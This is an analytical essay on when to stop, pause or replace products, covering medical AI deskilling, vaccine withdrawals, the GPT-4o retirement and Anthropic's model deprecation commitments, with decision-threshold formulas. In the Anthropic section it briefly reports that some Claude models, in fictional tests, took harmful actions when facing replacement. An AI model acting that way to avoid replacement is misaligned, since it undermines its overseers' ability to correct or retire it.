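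The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, these figures mean the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100 after the system was introduced.

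The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors may have missed more adenomas. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Doctors may also have tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the remaining patients. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

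van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the study under the same title, offer a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better-designed trials should test whether the effect is real.

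In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
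|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found that less experienced doctors had lost most of the benefit the AI had given them. In the terms used for drugs, this was a forgone benefit with no measurable transition cost.

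The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They had gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement with practice could have hidden a decline. Three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

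Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So any loss of skill may fade once people get used to working unaided. If so, removing a medical AI system would be most dangerous in the first weeks, which is also when a hospital would have had the least time to prepare.

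### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. The block was an early test of whether office workers had come to depend on a chatbot, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published two quite different answers.

Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Before the ban, a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation had a 2.4% chance of making a release on a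 given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The reported halving therefore depended on a rare event, and broader measures of activity showed no significant fall. Among programmers without a listed organisation, no measure fell significantly. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, and the economists suggested that setting these up had taken time away from work.

They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record some work in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. This may be because ChatGPT had been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code whose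 errors they could not recognise. Across all users, the daily chance of closing an issue, which is a logged bug or task, fell by about a third from 1.4%.

Neither paper is a good guide to what a ban would do now. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people could have rearranged their work around it, and the second paper covers just four working days of the ban. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with the same company's technology, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. The results are about what one would expect when a ban removes one tool from people who have others. A team whose product sends every customer request to a particular model is in a different position, as were some of Anthropic's customers when it switched off Claude Fable 5.

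### Character.AI's month of notice

Character.AI, an American company whose users chat with invented personalities, tried a more gradual removal. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. Nolan reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children (*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

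The ban would take full effect within 27 days, by 25 November. Until then, the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The company also promised them other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that under-18s lost open-ended chat from 25 November.

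Gradual removal suited this product because the suspected harm and the reliance both came largely from users' attachment to the characters. A teenager who talks to a character for hours may be in danger from that attachment, and may also be distressed when the character disappears. Adults had already protested at losing a familiar AI personality when OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o. But gradual removal also prolonged any harm the chats were doing, and a conversation could still be dangerous within a two-hour limit.

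The restriction also depends on knowing who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the company's plans for checking age, although child-safety advocates praised the ban. The company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside services. A teenager misclassified as an adult keeps access to the product without the protections designed for teenagers.

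It remains unclear whether Character.AI's ban left teenagers better off, or whether the month of reduced access helped. A useful evaluation would find out what they did instead, because those who spent the time with friends may have gained much more than those who moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, who may have gained nothing. Researchers could test the gradual reduction by comparing distress among teenagers who cut down slowly and those who stopped overnight, but Character.AI applied the same schedule to everyone.

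### When to delay a stop

Suppose that using a product for one more day does users *b* of good and *h* of harm, and that a day's preparation reduces the eventual transition cost by *s*. If *b* is larger than *h*, there is no reason to stop. If *h* is larger, it is still worth waiting another day when

*s* > *h* − *b*.

The disruption of switching away from a product is, by itself, a poor argument for delaying its withdrawal. If the product has to be withdrawn eventually, users will face that disruption whenever the withdrawal happens, and waiting helps only if someone uses the time to reduce it. Meanwhile, more people may come to rely on the product. The disruption is a stronger argument against a short pause that turns out to be mistaken, because users may have to switch away and then back.

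Notice of a pause or withdrawal helps users most when they have an alternative and someone tells them how to switch to it. After the valsartan recall, Jackevicius complained that regulators had notified doctors, who did not know which of their patients had the affected tablets. Pharmacies had the batch numbers and the patients' names. She proposed letting pharmacists make simple substitutions, which would spare patients a trip to an emergency department. Notice is less helpful to someone on natalizumab if the available alternatives do not control their disease.

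Reducing use of a product gradually helps when a sudden change would be harmful, because people's bodies or habits need time to adjust. It doesn't help a company that must rewrite its software, because the company needs the old product to work fully until the new one does.

A regulator or company can also close a product to new users and let existing ones continue. Let *B* be the benefit of continued use, *H* its harm and *T* the burden of moving off the product. A new user should start only if *B* > *H*, but an existing user does better to continue whenever *B* + *T* > *H*. The same product can therefore be right for an existing user but wrong for a new one with the same illness. However, the danger may grow with use, as the risk of PML does with natalizumab, so the people who have used a product longest may have the most reason to stop. A company that knows regulators will protect existing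 users also has an incentive to sign up as many people as possible before anyone looks closely at safety.

Some dangers are too urgent for a transition period. The valsartan patients could safely wait a month because each month added so little to their risk of cancer. An unexplained cluster of deaths, as with voxelotor, leaves much less time. The case for delay is also weaker when the product harms people other than its users, because those people bear the risk during the transition while the users benefit. If criminals can exploit an AI model, advance notice of its withdrawal may increase the danger, because they would learn how long they have left to use it.

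An urgent stop leaves users no time to prepare, so they have to prepare in advance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", regular sessions in which doctors work without the system, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A software company can prepare in a similar way by keeping a second model tested and ready to take over. Both measures cost money every month, even if nobody ever withdraws the product.

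## Replacing a product with a better one

A company that keeps a second AI model tested and ready can move its users quickly if it withdraws the first. Whether the users are better off depends on how well the second model does what they need. This is also true when a company withdraws a product with no known faults only because a better one is available.

The right comparison is between the old product and the next-best alternative, which is what users would actually turn to without it. That may be the better product, but it may also be an older one, or nothing. Suppose the old product does each user *P* of good after subtracting its harms, and the new one does *A*. Let *q* be the share of the old product's use that the new one really takes over during the period in question. Leaving transition cost aside, withdrawing the old product helps when

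*q* × *A* > *P*.

If the new product is 20% better, *q* must be above 1/1.2, or about 83%, so the withdrawal does net harm if more than one user in six goes without. Over five years, a ten-month wait for the new product also cancels the 20% improvement, even if everybody eventually gets it. If the new product costs twice as much per dose, a clinic with a fixed budget can treat only half as many patients, so the product has to be twice as good to match the old one.

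These quantities differ between groups of users, so a withdrawal can help one group and hurt another. A better product is a reason to recommend switching, but not by itself a reason to remove the old one. While both are available, people who would benefit from the new product can switch on their own. Withdrawal affects only those who would have kept using the old one, either out of habit or because the new one suits them worse.

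### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Before vaccines, it killed 352,000 to 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The FDA approved the first vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. It prevented about 80% of severe rotavirus illness.

In the trials, a few vaccinated babies had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. The excess was not statistically significant, but the label listed the condition as a possible side effect and officials watched for it, as *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts. They suspended vaccination in July 1999, after 15 reports. By the time Wyeth withdrew RotaShield that October, there were 101 confirmed cases. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years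 of age* puts the risk at 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated children.

About 4 million babies are born in the United States each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused about 400 blockages a year. Rotavirus was killing only 20 to 60 American children a year, and *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent for that reason. But a vaccine that is 80% effective would have prevented 16 to 48 of those deaths, and would have caused about 4 if 1 in 100 babies with a blockage died. Deaths alone therefore can't justify the American withdrawal. Justifying it also requires giving some extra weight to the harm of injuring healthy babies, or to keeping parents' confidence in other vaccines. Withdrawal was also easier to justify because the next-best alternative, giving fluids in hospital, nearly always worked.

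In poor countries many children had no such alternative. The lowest estimate of rotavirus deaths, 352,000 a year, is about 2,700 per million children, based on roughly 130 million births a year. Oral vaccines tend to work less well in poor countries, so if RotaShield had prevented only half of these deaths, it would have saved about 1,350 children per million while causing about 100 extra blockages. Up to 25% of children with a blockage die in developing countries, so up to 25 of these children would have died. Even if every blockage had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved more than 13 children for each one it killed.

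No poor country had been using RotaShield, which Wyeth sold only in the United States, but the end of the American recommendation led to its withdrawal worldwide, according to *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015*. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that the failure to test and use it in developing countries "may have cost millions of lives" over the following decade. That figure looks too high. Preventing half of all rotavirus deaths would have saved 1.8 to 3 million lives in ten years, but nearly every child in the world would have had to receive the vaccine from the start. Somebody would have had to run trials in Africa and Asia, pay for the doses and persuade governments to accept a vaccine that Americans had rejected. If it had reached a quarter of children, it would still have saved 440,000 to 740,000 lives.

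Giving RotaShield only to younger babies might have reduced the risk of bowel blockages by less than the pattern of cases suggested. Blockages seemed more common among babies vaccinated later, but *Epidemiology of intussusception in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a reanalysis that attributes at least part of this pattern to age itself, because blockages become much more common between two and six months whether or not a baby is vaccinated.

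The successors took years, partly because their makers had to look for a rare harm and so enrolled more than 60,000 infants in each main trial. Mexico licensed Rotarix in 2004, the FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries only in 2009. Both vaccines are safer than RotaShield. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a model of 135 poorer countries, estimates that vaccination causes 1 extra bowel blockage per 46,000 fully vaccinated children, and that it prevents 74,000 rotavirus deaths while causing 201 deaths. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports no significant increase in blockages in seven African countries using Rotarix.

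The improvement in safety was real, but it saved few lives compared with the number lost by waiting. If a quarter of cases are fatal, reducing the rate of blockages from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 46,000 saves about 20 lives per million children. Leaving a million children unvaccinated leads to about 1,350 deaths. So in a poor country that could have had RotaShield, each year of waiting for the better vaccine lost nearly 70 times as many lives as its greater safety would save in a year.

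### Denmark drops two vaccines

Denmark had other vaccines available when it stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 14 April 2021. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* gives this as a reason for the decision, along with the possible link to rare blood clots and an epidemic that was under control. The Journal's *Denmark abandons AstraZeneca vaccine, EMA to rule on J&J jab next week* (2021) reports that the agency's director, Søren Brostrøm, said he "would not hesitate" to use the vaccine if the epidemic were worse.

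Denmark's decision to drop the AstraZeneca vaccine set its national vaccination calendar back by three weeks, according to *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine* (Wenande, 2021). Denmark was then recording roughly 700 cases a day among 5.8 million people, or about 1 person in 400 over three weeks. At that level of infection, and with the death rates from the British Columbia study, waiting for another vaccine was safer for people under 50, though only slightly for those in their forties. Taking AstraZeneca's immediately was safer for people over 50. Denmark was vaccinating older people first, so few of them would have waited the full three weeks. This calculation leaves out the people whom an unvaccinated Dane might infect, and they made up most of the lives at stake in British Columbia.

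On 3 May the agency also dropped Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, on similar grounds (Danish Health Authority's *The Danish COVID-19 vaccine rollout continues*). The second decision was harder to justify than the first, because every vaccine a country gives up makes the remaining ones scarcer. Denmark softened both decisions later that month by letting people choose either vaccine outside the national programme after talking to a doctor. It also gave about 358,000 unused AstraZeneca doses to Kenya, where most people would otherwise have had no vaccine.

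### The polio vaccine switch

In 2016 countries around the world replaced an oral polio vaccine with one that was expected to be better. The old vaccine contained weakened live forms of all three types of poliovirus. Where few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus can pass from child to child and mutate until it causes paralysis again. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reported that the vaccine's type 2 strain had caused more than 97% of the 686 paralysis cases from such mutated viruses since 2006. Wild type 2 virus had not paralysed anyone since 1999, so the vaccine seemed to be the only remaining source of type 2 polio.

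Every country using the oral polio vaccine switched in April 2016 to a version containing only types 1 and 3. They switched together because a country that kept the old vaccine could have spread type 2 virus to neighbours whose children were no longer protected against it.

One injected dose of killed virus was meant to replace the oral vaccine's protection against type 2. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* explains that the injection protects a child from paralysis, but that an infected child can still pass the virus on in faeces. The oral vaccine had largely prevented this transmission. Some countries also got the injected vaccine late because manufacturers could not make enough. Any type 2 virus still circulating could therefore spread among children born after the switch.

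When type 2 polio outbreaks occurred after the switch to an oral vaccine without type 2, health workers responded with an oral vaccine containing type 2 alone. This could stop an outbreak, but it could also start another if the campaign missed too many children. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) reports that planners had expected outbreaks to fall towards zero within four years, assuming that health workers would control each one quickly. There were far more outbreaks than expected, over a wider area. A redesigned type 2 vaccine that is less likely to mutate came into use only in 2021, five years after the switch.

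An independent evaluation for the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which became public in draft in 2024, called the switch an "unqualified failure". It counted more than 3,300 children paralysed by type 2 outbreaks since 2016 and over $1.8 billion spent fighting them.

Some of those children would have been paralysed even without the switch. The old vaccine's type 2 strain had been causing about 70 such cases a year, or fewer than 600 over eight years, which leaves roughly 2,700 extra cases. The switch also prevented some cases in which the vaccine directly paralysed the child who swallowed it. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* gives that risk as less than 1 in 700,000 for the oral vaccine. If 100 million children a year took it, all three types together would cause at most about 1,100 of these cases in eight years, so removing one type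 could not have offset the 2,700 extra cases.

*The Switch From Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Bahl, Hasman and colleagues, 2017) describes the switch as a success in the 11 countries of WHO's South-East Asia Region. *Resource Needs for the Trivalent Oral Polio to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccine* (Holmes, Abimbola and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Indonesia's central government spent only $46,791 on it, though provinces and districts had costs of their own. Both studies looked at how the switch was carried out. They appeared little more than a year after it, so they could not cover later type 2 polio outbreaks, including one in Indonesia in 2022.

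### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

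By then, OpenAI said, it had built what it learnt from those users into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It said retiring the model would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many people liked the old model, because non-paying users couldn't select it.

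Developers kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), but not to the version that was updated to match ChatGPT's. OpenAI removed that version on 17 February, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The latest fixed version still available there dated from November 2024. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the remaining GPT-4o versions for removal in January 2027.

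### Was the newer model better for them?

OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but the model had a poor reputation for safety. In April 2025 the company had to undo an update that made the model flatter its users. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025 over his conversations with GPT-4o, and several other families later sued too. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

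Many of the protesters said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by running 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each with GPT-4o and two later models. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
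| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The result that Keeman and Keeman consider most critical for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice to a user having panic attacks.

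This is useful evidence that the newer model was safer in an emergency, but it doesn't show that users imagined the change. Michael Keeman's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human clinicians. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models OpenAI offered paying users in place of GPT-4o. Two replies can also get the same empathy score but sound quite different to someone who has talked to one model every day for a year.

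Two studies of posts under the hashtag #keep4o show what the protesters thought they were losing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described emotional attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent.

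The way OpenAI made the change seems to have caused some of the anger. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. But neither study can show how many users were worse off. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

Some of the distress may have been serious. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit discussions surrounding 30 occasions when companies changed or removed AI systems that people used as companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately afterwards, and several of these increases were larger where companies gave users less help with the transition. The researchers mostly chose events that had already provoked a documented backlash, so the average disruption is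 probably milder. Changes in who was posting could also explain part of the increase.

For these users, the next-best alternative was often another company's model. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports that in 2026 some of them petitioned Anthropic not to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, which one post called the closest substitute for what they had already lost. TecAdmin lists the model's tentative retirement date as 30 November 2026. Someone who keeps moving to the closest substitute may go through the same loss every year.

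### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic published a list of what retiring a model costs, even when its successor is more capable. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* names four costs:

- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it.
- **Users.** Some people find a particular model more useful or appealing than its successors.
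- **Research.** Scientists can no longer compare the old model with new ones.
- **Model welfare.** Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic published a help page for those users.

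Saving a model's weights costs little and makes a mistaken retirement reversible, but it doesn't help users while the model is offline. Advance notice helps them more. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal.

Anthropic says it does not keep every model running because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Some commenters on a forum post, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, question this. One points out that OpenAI offers about 100 models through its API, and another guesses that most of the expense is computing answers for millions of users. If so, an old model with few users should be cheap to run, and those users would need computing power on a newer model anyway. But each model also needs hardware standing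 ready and engineers to maintain it, however few people use it. Anthropic has published no figures that would settle the question.

The company went further with the next model it retired, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, just over six months after announcing the date, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for essays, which the model had asked for in its interview. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to do the same for every model, so users of a less popular one can't count on keeping it.

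### Does keeping the old product slow the move?

One objection to keeping an inferior product available is that it slows adoption of the better one, because users stay with what they know and engineers divide their time. The objection is strongest for products like the oral polio vaccine, because one country's continued use could endanger children in another. It is weaker for GPT-4o. Nearly everyone had stopped choosing that model while paying users could still select it, so keeping it available can't have stopped many people from switching.

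A company that keeps both products available for a while can see whether the new one is better, and for whom. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, so it could not see which users would have switched willingly. It learnt only from complaints that some creative work depended on GPT-4o.

Suppose 1,000 people still use an old model. The new one is better by 1 point each for 900 of them and worse by 12 points each for the other 100. Withdrawing the old model would gain 900 points and lose 1,200, even though nine in ten users would be better off. If the company instead makes the new model the default and keeps the old one available in a menu, most of the 900 will probably switch anyway, and the 100 can switch back. The remaining reasons to withdraw the old model would be to benefit the few who would gain but don't switch, to save the cost of running it, or to prevent harm to other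 people.

This defence is weak because it treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. That is reasonable for a novelist who finds that GPT-5 writes worse dialogue, but less so for someone attached to a model that flatters them, since the attachment may be part of the harm. Yet a company that dismisses every attached user as mistaken could justify any removal. To find out whether losing the model helps or harms users, the company could remove it from randomly chosen groups at different times, with their consent, and compare how they fare.

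Instead of withdrawing an old product completely, a company can close it to new users and charge the remaining ones what it costs to run. A vaccine maker could similarly stop sales in rich countries and keep supplying poor ones. With RotaShield, Wyeth would have had to keep making a vaccine for buyers who could pay very little. Health ministers in poor countries would have had to explain why a vaccine too dangerous for American babies was right for babies in their own countries, but they would have had a good reason, because those babies were far more likely to die without it.

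## Weighing a wrongful stop against a wrongful continuation

Researchers had a fair idea of RotaShield's risk by the time Wyeth withdrew it, but when a safety signal first appears, the danger may not exist. Either stopping or continuing can then be a mistake. A wrongful stop removes a product whose benefits in fact exceeded its harms, while a wrongful continuation keeps in use a product whose harms exceeded its benefits. Both terms describe outcomes, so even a sensible decision can turn out to be either.

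### The threshold probability

We can measure every benefit and harm over a fixed period, such as a month, in one unit, such as deaths. Let *B* be the product's benefit, *A* the benefit of the next-best alternative and *S* the harm caused by the transition. Let *H* be the harm the product does if the signal is real, and *p* the probability that it is real.

Continuing is worth *B* − *pH* on average, and stopping is worth *A* − *S*. So stopping is better when

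*p* > (*B* − *A* + *S*) / *H*.

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Suppose that, per million users per month, a product prevents 40 deaths but causes 100 if the signal is real. The alternative would prevent 25 deaths, and the change itself would cause 5. The threshold is (40 − 25 + 5)/100, or 20%. If *p* is 10%, continuing saves a net 30 lives on average and stopping saves 20. If *p* is 30%, continuing saves 10 and stopping still saves 20. With no alternative, *A* is zero and the threshold rises to 45%.

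Comparing the two errors gives the same answer. If the signal is false, stopping loses 20 lives. If it is real, continuing loses 80, because users end up 60 lives worse off instead of 20 better off. Stopping is therefore better when the probability that the signal is real exceeds 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a rule of this kind for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *b*/*h*), where *b* is the net gain from treating someone who has the disease and *h* is the net harm from treating someone who does not. Here, stopping corresponds to treatment and a real signal to having the disease, so *b* is 80 and *h* is 20.

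If *H* were below 20, the threshold would exceed 100%, and the product should stay in use even if the danger were certain. RotaShield in poor countries was such a case. If *A* exceeded *B* + *S*, the threshold would be negative, and replacing the product would make sense even without a safety signal.

Users bear the burden of switching (*S*) once, while the other quantities recur every month. Over six months, the threshold in the example falls to (90 + 5)/600, or about 16%. If a one-month pause makes users switch away and then back, *S* doubles and the threshold is 25%. Ignoring what might be learned during a pause, it takes somewhat stronger evidence to justify a short pause than a long one.

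### Problems with the formula

An average over all users can hide groups that need different decisions. Suppose half the million users are old and half are young. Stopping for a month would cause 18 deaths among the old and 2 among the young, while continuing would cause 50 in each group if the danger is real. Stopping is then better for the old only if *p* is above 36%, but better for the young if *p* is above 4%. At *p* = 20%, stopping for everyone and continuing for everyone both lead to 20 expected deaths, while stopping only for the young leads to 12.

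Consent matters too, because a patient who knows the odds can weigh them herself. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes how Zeckhauser's wife decided to have a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Her doctors disliked the procedure because it killed 4% of patients. When the couple pressed them for the gain in survival, the doctors guessed 10%, and she went ahead. Choices like hers favour a warning over a withdrawal, but only if users can learn the odds and nobody else bears the harm.

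Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves count a death caused by a drug and a death it could have prevented equally, but they also allow for giving the first more weight, to reflect omission bias. Someone who counts a death caused by the drug as 1.5 times as bad would barely accept a 10% chance of being killed by it in return for a 15% chance of being saved. In the example, that weight lowers the threshold from 20% to 13%. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight but let the patient choose its size.

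The harms of stopping a product and of continuing it are easier to compare when both are deaths than when they differ in kind. If an arthritis drug greatly reduces pain but gives 1 user in 100,000 a fatal heart attack, someone has to judge how much pain relief justifies that risk. Counting cases is not enough. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that among 1,000 women, tamoxifen or raloxifene prevents 7 to 9 invasive breast cancers over five years but causes 4 to 7 blood clots and 4 uterine cancers. By raw count, the drugs do slightly more harm than good. A medical panel still suggested them for some women, which makes sense if those women have a higher risk of breast cancer or if most clots are less serious than a cancer.

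A very large harm can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose a real signal means 100 deaths a month in 99 cases out of 100, but 10,000 in the remaining case. The average harm is 199 deaths a month, and the threshold falls to 10%. If the worst case is a million deaths, the threshold is 0.2%. A painkiller can kill only the people who take it, but a product that can be used to attack others might kill more people than use it. The decision then depends on the 1-in-100 figure, for which there may be no data.

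Ignoring worst cases would be reckless, but combining several cautious assumptions can overstate a risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research on the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose analysts sometimes used a near-worst value for each of several factors. Multiplying those values gave a risk estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the plausible range.

Finally, nobody knows *p* exactly. For a single decision that cannot change later, only the average matters, so if two equally credible experts say 10% and 50%, the regulator should use 30%. Often it need not settle on a figure, because every plausible value lies on the same side of the threshold. *H* is the harm if the signal is real, so an estimate of harm that already allows for a false alarm should not be multiplied by *p*, because that would count the same doubt twice.

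### Pricing the two errors in drug approval

Regulators can make similar errors before a drug goes on sale. They can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). The FDA's usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of a Type I error. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict the standard should be for each of 25 deadly diseases.

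The working paper behind the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method. It assumes that a drug either works or has nothing but side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. The average cost of a trial and the decision that follows is then

½ × *c*₁ × (*Nα* + *n*) + ½ × *c*₂ × *N* × (*β* + *γn*).

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease, *n* is the number in each half of the trial, and *α* and *β* are the chances of a Type I and a Type II error. The cost per patient is *c*₁ for taking a useless drug and *c*₂ for going without a good one. A larger trial gives a useless drug to more volunteers and delays a good drug for everybody by an amount that depends on *γ*. The best trial has the size and pass mark that minimize the total cost.

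Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₂ from American data on the burden of each disease. They added deaths to years lived with disability, counting a year with a mild condition as a small fraction, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They did the same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment and used the result, 0.07, as *c*₁ for every drug.

| Disease | Cost of missing a good drug (*c*₂) | Best Type I error rate |
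|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

So the usual 2.5% significance level is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for diabetes. The 2019 article gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By the same costs, a pancreatic cancer drug deserves approval after the trial if the chance that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%. The threshold for a prostate cancer drug is 58%.

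The exact rates are sensitive to the method's assumptions. Raising the assumed pre-trial chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% increases the best error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial also gets smaller. The method also treats a missed drug as if it would have removed the whole burden of the disease, which few drugs do. Under the paper's formulas, a drug that removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer would have a best error rate below 4%.

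A looser standard would also change which drugs companies test, as *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) points out. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a final-stage trial at about $200 million. With a 2.5% error rate, a company that knew its drug was useless could expect to profit from a trial only if approval were worth more than $8 billion. With a 27.9% rate, that threshold would fall to about $720 million. More bad candidates would then enter trials, and the assumption of even odds would no longer hold.

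### From approval to withdrawal

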